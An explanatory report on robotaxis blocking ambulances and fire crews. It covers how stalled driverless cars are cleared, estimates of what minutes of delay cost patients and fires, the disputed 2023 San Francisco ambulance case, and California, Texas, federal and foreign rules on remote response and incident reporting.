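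A trained employee on board does not have to call anyone, explain the problem or ask for permission, which removes three of the five steps. The test driver or safety monitor only has to notice the problem and drive, although a monitor in the passenger seat also has to move to the driver's seat. This is the fastest form of human intervention, but it costs one salary per car, the expense that robotaxi companies are trying to eliminate.

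On Interstate 280, Waymo's employee asked the police to drive the car even though a passenger was sitting in it. The company cannot easily tell remotely whether a passenger has a license, is sober or knows the car, and many people take a robotaxi home because they have been drinking. Passengers can also cause stops. Tesla's cars, for example, are designed to park and switch off the automation if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt.

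The owner of a level 4 car with ordinary controls would find it easier to take over, because the manufacturer could let them drive without a call. The company would have to decide whether the car should let anyone in the seat drive or only a person it recognizes, which is a smaller version of the identity problem.

### No wheel to take

Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals, so responders can't drive them away as a last resort. In Dallas, Banda drove the car away after the remote agent's attempt failed. If it had been a Cybercab, he would have had to wait for another remote attempt, push the car or call a tow truck.

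This makes the connection to the company much more important. Tesla's staff could still clear a street by driving the car remotely, if the link works and somebody answers. Zoox's agents only advise the software, so if the software has failed, somebody has to come to the car.

One or two firefighters can push a 2,000-kilogram car along a flat street, because keeping it rolling takes about 200 newtons, roughly the effort of holding up a 20-kilogram weight. Pushing it up a 5 percent slope takes about six times as much force, and the car will run away downhill if they lose their grip. The front wheels also stay at the angle where the software left them, so a car that stopped halfway through a U-turn would roll in a curve, perhaps into a parked car, unless remote staff could straighten the wheels first. Tesla's Tow Mode does not work if the car's low-voltage battery is dead.

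Cars without manual controls do have an advantage, because a thief or an angry passenger cannot take over the driving, and staff no longer have to judge whether a caller is really a police officer before handing over a car that can do 80 mph. The risk moves to the remote link, where an attacker would have to break into the company's systems rather than impersonate an officer.

Regulators may make cars without manual controls more common. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* describes a plan by the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, that would let companies leave out brake pedals and levers, and raises the question of how responders would then override a car in an emergency. One possible answer is a small controller that plugs into a port on the outside and moves the car at walking pace. Fire crews could carry one if every company used the same port. Until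 something like that exists, a crew that cannot reach the company or push the car aside by hand will have to wait for a tow truck or push the car away with the fire engine.

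## What minutes of delay cost an emergency response

When a stopped car holds up an ambulance or a fire engine, the worst harm is to someone who may be several streets away. The harm depends on the kind of emergency, whether another crew can get there, and how long the car stays in the way. It can't be observed directly because nobody can see what would have happened on a clear road. Estimating it takes two steps, first working out how many minutes the patient lost because of the blocked road, and then how those minutes affected the patient's chance of survival.

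### From a blocked road to a late crew

A patient often loses less time than the blocked crew does. Let *b* be the number of minutes the car blocks the first crew, *e* the extra minutes a detour would take, and *g* the gap before a second crew with the same equipment arrives by another street. At best, help is late by

$$D = \min(b,\ e,\ g)$$

In Dallas, the deputy constable took about three and a half minutes to clear the street. But if a detour would have added two minutes, and a second engine was one minute behind the first on another street, the people waiting for help would have lost only one minute.

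The formula assumes that the crew knows how long the car will stay, but the crew doesn't know. A crew that waits two minutes for the car to move and then takes a two-minute detour loses four minutes, more than it would have lost by waiting in the Dallas case. Company staff can therefore help a crew just by telling it quickly that the car won't move.

A second crew also does little to help a patient who is already in the blocked ambulance. On the way to the hospital, usually only *b* and *e* count.

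### When a heart stops

Researchers have studied the cost of delay most closely for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the person collapses. CPR keeps some blood moving, a shock from a defibrillator can restore a normal rhythm, and paramedics then give advanced care such as drugs and a breathing tube. A simple equation, which researchers fitted to 1,667 arrests in King County, Washington, relates survival to the timing of all three:

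$$S = 67 - 2.3\,t_{\text{CPR}} - 1.1\,t_{\text{shock}} - 2.1\,t_{\text{advanced}}$$

Here *S* is the percentage of patients who survive, and each *t* is the number of minutes from the collapse to that treatment. If all three treatments began at the moment of collapse, 67 percent of patients would survive. Survival falls by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without any of them. The harm from a blockage depends on which treatments the blocked crew was bringing.

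| The patient's situation | Points lost if the crew is 2 minutes late, about as long as in Austin | Points lost if it is 3.5 minutes late, about as long as in Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Another crew is giving CPR and shocks, and only advanced care is late | 4 | 7 |
| A bystander is giving CPR, and shocks and advanced care are late | 6 | 11 |
| Nobody is helping, and all three are late | 11 | 19 |

No published account of the Austin or Dallas incidents mentions a patient in cardiac arrest whose treatment the car delayed, so the table shows only the harm that delays of that length could cause.

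For most patients, these are upper estimates. The researchers selected people with a good chance of surviving. All had heart disease, had collapsed before the crew arrived, and were in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can end. Survival among all people whose hearts stop outside a hospital is generally between 2 and 12 percent, so delay could not lower it by 19 points.

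A rough correction is to apply the proportional drop in survival rather than the drop in percentage points. If a bystander starts CPR after 4 minutes, the first shock comes after 8 and advanced care after 10, the equation gives 28 percent survival. If the crew is 3.5 minutes late, it gives 17 percent, which is about two-fifths lower. In a group where 10 percent normally survive, a two-fifths drop is 4 percentage points. Even 4 points may be too high, since a shock cannot fix the heart rhythm many of those patients have.

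The straight line also fails for long waits. If nobody starts CPR until the crew arrives after 8 minutes, and advanced care follows at 10, the equation gives a survival rate of 19 percent. Another 3.5 minutes of delay takes it slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the real curve must flatten out. *The early minutes of in-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of hospital patients, models survival with a curve of this kind. In its model, about 70 percent of patients with a shockable rhythm survive if shocked after 1 minute, and about 3 percent if shocked after 10 minutes without CPR.

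If survival falls by the same proportion every minute between those two points, a 3.5-minute delay lowers it by 49 percentage points when the shock would otherwise have come after 1 minute, but by only 7 when it would have come after 6.5. Ambulances seldom arrive within the first minute or two, so blocking one usually causes a loss closer to 7 points. These numbers come from hospital patients and may not apply to people who collapse on the street, but the curve probably has a similar shape.

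The effect of late advanced care is the least certain part of the equation. *Association of prehospital advanced airway and epinephrine with survival* covers a more recent group of patients, in which 22.1 percent of those who got only basic life support survived to leave the hospital, against 7.5 percent of those who also got a breathing device and epinephrine. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the extra treatment was harmful, because patients who revive after the first shock don't need it, which leaves the hardest cases in the group that gets everything. Similarly, if the King County patients whom paramedics reached quickly also differed in other ways, some of the 2.1 points a minute may reflect those differences and not the delay.

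### Heart attacks on marathon days

In a heart attack, an artery is blocked but the heart usually keeps beating, so each minute of delay does less harm than in a cardiac arrest. Marathons are the closest thing to an experiment on blocked streets, because cities close roads on dates that have nothing to do with who falls ill.

*Delays in emergency care and mortality during major US marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017) used records from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, to study patients aged 65 and over admitted to hospitals with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 marathon cities from 2002 to 2012. Of the 1,145 patients admitted on marathon days, 323 (28.2 percent) died within 30 days, compared with 2,757 of the 11,074 (24.9 percent) admitted on the same weekday in the five weeks before and after. The difference is 3.3 percentage points, or about 38 additional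 deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.7 to 6.0 points, or about 8 to 69 deaths.

On marathon mornings, ambulances took 4.4 minutes longer to get from the scene to the hospital. They were no slower in the evening, when the roads had reopened, or in areas away from the route. Patients had similar characteristics on marathon and non-marathon days, and their treatment did not differ significantly. Jena told WBUR (2017) that blaming the road closures was "almost a diagnosis of exclusion", but the study does not establish cause and effect (Medical Xpress, 2017).

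If the road closures caused all the extra deaths and 4.4 minutes was the whole delay, each minute raised mortality by 0.75 percentage points, and a 3.5-minute blockage would raise it by 2.6. The real effect per minute was probably smaller, because many patients were delayed by more than 4.4 minutes. The 4.4-minute figure leaves out any delay before the ambulance reached the patient, as well as the quarter of patients who drove themselves or got a lift. Jena told Wood in *Running a Risk* that those patients' delays were "certainly larger" than the ambulances'.

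A stalled car blocks one street for minutes, but it may delay an ambulance crew more than its size suggests because it comes without warning. By contrast, ambulance services know months ahead when a marathon will close miles of road for hours.

### Injuries and everyday calls

Studies that pool all kinds of ambulance calls, or all injured patients, have often found little or no link between a few minutes' difference in response time and death. These results are compatible with the findings on cardiac arrest, because most calls are not so urgent that minutes matter. The calls about passengers asleep in Austin robotaxis are an extreme example, since very few of those passengers needed a hospital.

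If one call in 100 is a cardiac arrest, and a delay lowers survival by 4 percentage points in those calls but has no effect on the others, the delay adds 4 deaths per 10,000 calls. A study of a few thousand calls would be too small to distinguish that increase from chance.

Another problem with the pooled studies is that dispatchers send crews fastest to the patients who sound sickest, so short response times go with more deaths. This can hide a real benefit of speed. The marathon study largely avoids this problem.

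Averages are just as misleading for injuries. Someone bleeding internally may need a surgeon within minutes, while someone with a broken wrist can wait an hour. A tourniquet can slow bleeding from a leg until surgery, but it can't help with bleeding inside the skull. For the worst injuries, reaching the operating room quickly often matters more than getting first aid quickly, so blocking an ambulance on its way to the hospital can do more harm than blocking it on its way to the patient.

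### How a fire grows while the engine waits

Fire engineers often approximate the early growth of a fire with the formula

$$Q = \alpha t^2$$

where *Q* is the heat output, *t* the time since the fire took hold and *α* a constant for how quickly the material burns. A fire that engineers class as "fast" reaches about 1 megawatt (MW) after two and a half minutes, which makes *α* about 0.047 kilowatts per second squared. After 5 minutes its output is 4.2 MW, and after 8.5 minutes it is 12.2 MW. A delay of 3.5 minutes nearly triples it. A slower fire also nearly triples over the same period, but from a lower starting point. A "medium" fire goes from about 1.1 MW to 3 MW.

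At a state hearing in August 2023, fire, police and transport officials from San Francisco presented a more alarming figure, that a fire's size "can double in one minute" (slides by Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders*, 2023). Under the formula, a fire doubles that fast only for about the first two and a half minutes. At 5 minutes, doubling takes about two more minutes. Real fires can grow faster than the formula predicts when a room flashes over, meaning that nearly everything in it catches fire at once.

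The formula also leaves out the air supply. By a common rule of thumb, one ordinary open door lets in enough air for a fire of about 3.4 MW, which a fast fire reaches after four and a half minutes. The fire can grow to 12 MW only if a window breaks or the flames spread to other rooms. So in a small apartment, a delay from 5 to 8.5 minutes matters mostly because it may give the fire time to spread beyond the room where it started.

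A fire also grows for longer before an engine arrives than the examples suggest, because someone has to notice it and call, and the crew has to get dressed and drive. If an engine that would have arrived 10 minutes after the fire took hold arrives after 13.5, the formula gives an 82 percent increase in heat output instead of a near tripling. Heat output is also a poor measure of harm to people, since smoke kills many victims, and the occupants may already be outside or dead. Nobody can convert megawatts into a number of lives the way the King County equation converts minutes into a chance of survival.

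### Why most blockages do no measurable harm

Blocking a crew can cause an additional death only when minutes count, nobody else is already giving the treatment, and no other crew or street can make up the time. Suppose that one blocked run in 100 is to a cardiac arrest, that no other crew or route is available in half of those, and that the delay then lowers the chance of survival by 4 percentage points. That would mean one additional death for every 5,000 blockages. With the 19-point drop in the worst row of the table, it would be about one for every 1,050. Both figures are illustrations and leave out fires, severe injuries and every other urgent call.

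By August 7, 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, Nicholson and colleagues told the hearing. Only some of these were blockages, because three of the five report categories concerned moving cars, such as near misses with equipment. Even if all 50 had been blockages, that rate would imply one death from cardiac arrest every 13 to 60 years under the assumptions above. The city thinks only a fraction of driverless car incidents are reported to it, and fleets have grown since. A single San Francisco engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, so a rare effect would be very hard to find in the department's overall results.

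The known cases fit this pattern. After a shooting in San Francisco that wounded nine people, a video seemed to show a robotaxi blocking emergency crews, but the police and fire departments later told NBC News that it had delayed nobody. The fire department said the episode "could have been catastrophic" without a second free lane. In Austin, the ambulance turned around, but other crews had already reached the victims. John Nohinek, a lawyer who tracks such cases, told CBS News that the city had been "very lucky".

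A delay is more dangerous when responders have no detour and no second crew to send. A fire engine behind a blocked station door has no detour, and a ladder truck on a narrow street may not have one either. In a large disaster, every crew is busy, and many cars can stall at once. During the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco, Waymo cars held up one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. The agency's account doesn't include the reason for the ambulance call, but a patient in cardiac arrest would have depended entirely on someone else for help during a delay that long.

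In the waiting rule for stopped cars, the harm from each minute of delay, *r*, is therefore tiny on average but enormous in a few cases. A company that set *r* at the average would leave its car blocking an ambulance even when the delay could do serious harm.

### The patient at Seventh and Harrison

San Francisco paramedics blamed stopped robotaxis for contributing to a patient's poor outcome. On August 14, 2023, at around 11 p.m. (GM Authority, 2023), a 69-year-old man was crossing Harrison Street behind a stopped city bus. He fell as the bus moved off, and it hit him. He had severe head injuries and was bleeding so badly from the left leg that the crew applied a tourniquet (SFist, 2023). He died about half an hour after reaching the hospital, 2.4 miles (4 km) away.

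The ambulance team wrote that two stopped Cruise cars had kept them from leaving, and that "this delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome". Cruise denied this. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) describes the reports and the footage Cruise showed the newspaper. Bindman's *Patient dies after robotaxis block San Francisco ambulance* adds detail from the crew's side.

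| Point in dispute | Fire department reports | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Where the robotaxis were | Both stopped in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street | One left before the crew loaded the patient; the other stayed in the right lane until the ambulance had gone |
| Whether there was a way out | The two cars and an empty police car blocked the only exits | Other vehicles, including another ambulance, passed the stopped car |
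| How long the delay was | No duration given | No delay; the ambulance passed the stopped car about 90 seconds after loading |
| Evidence | Written accounts by the people on the spot | Video footage of the scene |

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggested. Cruise accepts that one of its cars stood in the street until the ambulance had left. If Cruise's timing is right, the ambulance lost at most 90 seconds after loading, and the crew would have spent some of that time on ordinary tasks such as securing the patient. But the footage does not show how much of that time they spent looking for a way through. A gap that other vehicles used earlier may also have closed by the time the ambulance was ready to leave.

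The police car makes it harder to assign blame. According to the fire department's own account, somebody had to move it before the ambulance could leave. An officer had parked it and left it empty, so the crew was either trying to move the robotaxis or looking for the officer. If moving any one of the three vehicles would have opened a lane, all three contributed to the delay.

Neither side published medical evidence on whether the delay affected the man's chances. The cardiac arrest equation doesn't apply, because he had severe injuries, not a sudden failure of the heart. He had a head injury and died soon after reaching the hospital, so it's unlikely that the 90-second delay decided the outcome, though it's possible.

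Both sides also had a stake in the answer. Four days earlier, state regulators had let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid service over the fire department's objections. In September, the fire department and SFMTA, the city transport agency, confirmed in a joint statement that a bus had hit the man. According to Gizmodo, they also said that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs". SFMTA ran the bus, so it had its own reasons to word the statement carefully.

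Some later accounts went further than the statement did. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 563*, city officials stated that the delay did not contribute to the death. Friedman, in *A Bus Driver Killed a Man, the City Blamed Tech*, took the statement to mean that the incident had nothing to do with the robotaxis. The quoted sentence gives only the chief's position on the cause of death. It does not refute the crew's claim that the cars had held them up, which remains neither proved nor disproved.

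### The records that are missing

To link a blockage to an outcome, investigators would need four records with matching clocks:

1. The ambulance's or engine's position over time, with the moment the crew was ready to move.
2. The robotaxi's log and video, including its requests for help and the replies.
3. The dispatch record, with the type of call and the arrival times of every other crew.
4. The patient's medical record, from the first heart rhythm to the result in the hospital.

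Even then, the effect of a delay would seldom be clear in a single case. Researchers could learn from the records that a patient lost 90 seconds, but they would have to use data from other patients to estimate the probability that the delay changed the outcome. To measure the effect of robotaxis themselves, they would have to pool many blockages and compare them with similar runs on clear roads. Jena and colleagues had 1,145 admissions on marathon days, and their estimate still ranged from 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points.

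In August 2023, San Francisco did not even have a count of unexpected stops by driverless cars. The city had almost 600 reports of incidents since driverless service began, but a Cruise filing that Nicholson and colleagues showed at the hearing had the relevant figures blacked out. They said California regulators "collect no data documenting the frequency or impacts" of these incidents. According to The New York Times, companies then had to report only collisions to regulators. The published figures from San Francisco and Austin count incidents but do not show what happened to patients.

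Much of the missing information probably already exists in separate systems. Dispatch centers log when crews arrive, robotaxis record their own movements, and King County has tracked cardiac arrests since 1976. Where such a registry exists, a dispatcher could note "blocked by a vehicle" with a start and end time, and the robotaxi company could provide the matching log. Researchers would then need the hospital's permission to use the patient's record, and several years of cases. Dispatchers would also need to note delays caused by human-driven vehicles, such as the police car on Harrison Street, so that researchers could tell whether robotaxis delay crews more often than other vehicles do.

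## Rules on how fast a human must answer

During the December 2025 blackout, a San Francisco dispatcher waited 53 minutes for Waymo to answer the phone. Since July 1, 2026, companies with driverless cars in California have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. That limit would have greatly shortened the dispatcher's wait, but it would have helped little in Austin, where the officer got through quickly and then needed longer to switch off the automation and drive the car away.

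### California's 30 seconds

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted the rules on April 28, 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The binding text for cars in public service is California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For level 4 and 5 vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), a company must certify, among other things, that:

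- it staffs a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, so that someone picks up within 30 seconds;
- an official next to the car can reach its staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device;
- it has remote staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- it orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message from an official.

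The 30-second limit covers only the time it takes to get through to the company, which is one of the five steps between a car blocking a street and someone driving it away. A company that answers in 25 seconds complies even if it then takes five minutes to release the car. A company that answers in 35 seconds and releases the car 20 seconds later breaks the rule, although it clears the street more than four minutes sooner.

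The rule has some effect on the later steps because whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, which should rule out a call center that only takes messages. But California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the definitions for both sets of rules, does not define that term, and it counts customer support and dispatching as remote operations support. The power to release the car is a separate item on the list, so the person who answers may still have to find a colleague who has it.

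That item is also loosely worded. Read literally, the "or" means that a company's staff need to be able to do only one of the three things, and immobilizing a car that is already stopped across a street does not help. The DMV probably means that staff must be able to do whichever one the official needs.

The limit will be hardest to meet when many cars stall at once. Suppose 30 officials call within five minutes and each call takes four minutes. A company would need 24 people answering to keep up. With five, the last caller would wait about 16 minutes. The rule has no exception for blackouts, so a company has to plan its hotline for the day it gets the most calls.

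Companies must also give first responders instructions for getting the car off the road "independently or in concert with" remote staff. These instructions may be as useful as the phone deadline, because they are the only part of the scheme that still works when nobody answers. But they help a fire crew little if the company's only independent method is to call a tow truck.

California set no comparable deadline for answering the car itself. The California DMV's section on remote assistants requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents to have available, but sets no limit on the wait or the number of cars per agent. In the December blackout, the cars in the intersections were waiting for answers from remote agents.

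### Two minutes to give an order

California's regulation gives a company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet" when an area is closed, which is easier than emptying the area in that time. Some press reports give the impression that the area must be empty within two minutes. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, for example, describes clearing vehicles from emergency zones within two minutes of receiving the order. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) also describes the requirement as a duty to direct the fleet.

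A car at the center of an area with a radius of 1,000 feet (300 meters) needs about 45 seconds to drive out at 15 mph, so on an open street it would be gone within three minutes of the message. A car that has stalled or is boxed in by fire engines will stay where it is, even though the company has complied with the rule.

The order is more useful for keeping other cars away. In the Austin shooting, the Waymo car stopped in front of the ambulance about eight minutes after the first emergency call. If a dispatcher had sent a message covering that street within five minutes of the call, and Waymo had taken its full two minutes, the order would have gone out about a minute before the car stopped there. That might have been too late to stop that car, but it would probably have kept away the four or five others that stood in the ambulance corridor a few minutes later.

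These rules depend on somebody sending the message while also handling a shooting or a fire. The agency has to sign up before the emergency, because a company has 30 business days after sign-up to supply what the agency needs to send messages.

### A notice without a fine

Before July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which an officer can issue to the company. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

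The section on these notices sets no fine, although KTVU's headline calls them traffic tickets and the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, describes officers citing companies for moving violations. A notice gives the DMV evidence, and the DMV can then demand video and sensor data and, if it finds a pattern, restrict the company's permit.

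Officers can issue notices for stalls as well as for bad driving, because California's vehicle code forbids stopping in an intersection or within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway. A restriction on its permit would cost a large company far more than a parking fine, so the lack of a fine may not matter much. But a single blockage is unlikely to lead to a restriction, so a company has little to fear from one notice, even if its car blocked an ambulance.

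### Texas

Bensley, in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, reports that Texas now requires operators to have a license and an emergency plan, gives the public a way to complain, and gives regulators stronger powers to intervene. The legislature passed the underlying law, SB 2807, in 2025, before the blockages in Austin and Dallas, although Bensley presents the rules as a response to them.

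Bensley describes no deadline for picking up a call or moving a car. An officer can learn from an emergency plan whom to call and how to switch off the automation. That information would have helped the Dallas deputy who first grabbed the steering wheel, but it would not have made the Waymo agent ask for his badge number any sooner. The power to intervene could matter more if the state uses it against companies whose plans work badly in practice.

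### The federal letter

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He said cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that the scenes are rare "edge cases".

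In safety engineering, a system has a functional insufficiency when no part is broken but its design is not good enough for the situations it meets. The lack of a malfunction is therefore no excuse. But identifying a functional insufficiency is not the same as formally finding a safety defect, which is the finding that lets NHTSA order a recall.

Morrison set no performance standard or response time. He promised to schedule meetings with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. He pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* noted that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for doing the same. Senator Markey has asked the agency to investigate the companies' remote operations, but by mid-July NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the blocked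 emergency scenes.

On July 30, NHTSA announced a wider package on self-driving cars. It includes a public docket to collect comments on new federal guidance that would cover emergency responders, remote assistance and what cars do after a crash (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). It is unclear how much of this came from the meetings. Guidance is voluntary, so even a good response time in it would not be binding.

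A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, would turn the letter's demands into law. According to Fischer, it would require a 24-hour hotline with a 30-second response standard. It would also let officials close an area to self-driving cars for up to 72 hours, and companies would have to comply within two minutes. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support responders. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, which are the bill's main advance on California's rules. The bill has the same weakness if "response" means picking up the phone, and the two-minute deadline will mean little unless Congress or NHTSA defines compliance as cars leaving the area.

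Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws, to avoid rules that differ from state to state. If the program exempted companies from California's hotline rule, which sets the only firm deadline, and had no equivalent rule, those companies would no longer have a firm deadline for answering.

### Removing the controls

Federal car standards were written for cars with human drivers, so companies such as Zoox have needed exemptions. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists the standards the agency is rewriting for driverless cars, including those for gear shifting and braking. The agency expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes. The July 30 package also lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

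More cars on the street may therefore have no controls for an officer to use. California doesn't require these cars to have an override system, but if a car has one, it must let police and firefighters stop or move the car. The quality of the remote staff's answer matters much more for a car without controls or an override than for a Jaguar, but the law still limits only how soon staff pick up.

### The freeway ban and the November recall

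On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, the toughest action any regulator has taken this year. The ban concerned cars that kept going when they should have yielded or stayed out. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV cited three Waymo cars that drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt.

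Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May over construction zones and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the fixes that followed it. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states and continues to drive on ordinary streets.

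On November 20, Waymo recalled its robotaxis again. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that the recall covers how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person is directing traffic by hand, and that the remedy is a software update. Hogan argues that these situations were always going to be the hard part for robotaxis, because driving depends on reading people as well as following written rules. A car that misreads an officer may drive through a junction when it should wait. Police complaints in Austin included cars that stood still while officers waved at them.

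The DMV imposed the ban by declaring an "imminent hazard". Its rules define this as a substantial likelihood that a severe injury, or the worsening of one, may occur before an investigation can finish. A company has five days to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21, but the ban stays in force in the meantime. For less urgent problems, the DMV can cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person on board.

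This definition fits a car that drives into a group of road workers much better than one that blocks a lane. In principle, it also covers stalls, because delaying an ambulance can make an injury worse. But most blockages cause no measurable harm, so the DMV would struggle to show that any one of them created a substantial likelihood of severe injury. A mass stall during an earthquake would be a much stronger case.

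Strict enforcement against cars that drive past cones or police officers can also lead to more stopped cars. The easiest way to prevent a car from driving past them is to make it stop and ask for help whenever it is unsure. That may be right on a freeway with workers on the road, but on city streets it would leave more cars stopped and send more requests to the same agents. A regulator that counted only the cars that failed to stop would record this as an improvement.

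### Britain, Germany and China

Some countries require the person in the car to respond. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorized self-driving car is its "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car issues a "transition demand", that person must take control within a set period. The immunity ends when that period does, whether or not they have taken control.

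The Act doesn't set a number of seconds. The period has to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and the car must be able to cope safely if they don't. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after an ignored request before beginning its minimal risk maneuver, except in an emergency. In the British simulator study of unhurried takeovers, the slowest driver needed 25.7 seconds, so that driver's car could already have been stopping for 15 seconds.

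For cars with nobody in the driver's seat, the Act requires a licensed operator and leaves the operator's detailed duties to later regulations, which could include a response time.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, when a car reaches a minimal risk condition, the remote technical supervisor must contact the passengers and take the necessary steps to secure traffic "unverzüglich", which in German law means without culpable delay. A court could find two minutes too slow in front of a fire station and ten minutes acceptable on a quiet street, which fits the actual harm caused by waiting better than a single deadline. But without a fixed response time, operators don't know how many staff they need and officers have no set limit to enforce.

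China's transport ministry took another approach. Its December 2023 guidelines call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis, while Waymo has one agent on duty for about 43 cars. At the Chinese ratio, a long queue can hardly form, even if every car asks for help at once. But a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty, where Waymo has 70 agents, and the officers couldn't help if the cars lost their connection.

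### Who sees the figures

A deadline is useful only if records show whether companies meet it. California now requires a report on each "vehicle immobilization", quarterly for cars in public service and monthly for test cars. The report must include how many minutes the car stood before a human drove it, what the company tried first, who moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station. It must also include whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 meters of each other. San Francisco officials asked for such figures in 2023.

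But the definition leaves out most stalls. An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A stop does not count if the car moves on after a remote assistant answers. In the December blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but crews and first responders had to move only 64 cars. Under the new definition, Waymo would have had to report at most those 64, about 4 percent of the stops. The cars that held up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin would also have gone unreported, because they moved once responders had contacted Waymo's remote staff.

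The DMV may not have intended this. Its form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way the car may have left the lane, which makes no sense if stops that end this way don't count. The two-minute test in NHTSA's earlier permission for Zoox was broader, because it counted any kind of outside help.

The reports also have no field for when an official called, when someone picked up or when staff released the car, so the DMV cannot use them to check the 30-second rule. It can demand information about particular incidents. Police and fire departments can compare their own call logs, but each would see only its own calls.

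Companies must tell the DMV more about remote assistance than they told Senator Markey. To get a permit, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe enough. It must describe how remote assistance works, including response times, and give the average and maximum latency between car and assistant. The maximum is especially useful because the longest delays leave cars in the road.

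Companies send these figures to the DMV, but the reporting rules do not require them to publish the figures. A company can mark material as confidential and submit a redacted version, which the public may be able to get through a records request. The DMV has published companies' reports on crashes and disengagements for years, so it may do the same with immobilizations. But Waymo has treated the number of stalled cars as a trade secret before, and Cruise blacked out its count of unexpected stops in 2023. If companies redact the minutes and locations, a city could be unable to tell whether a rule about its streets is working.
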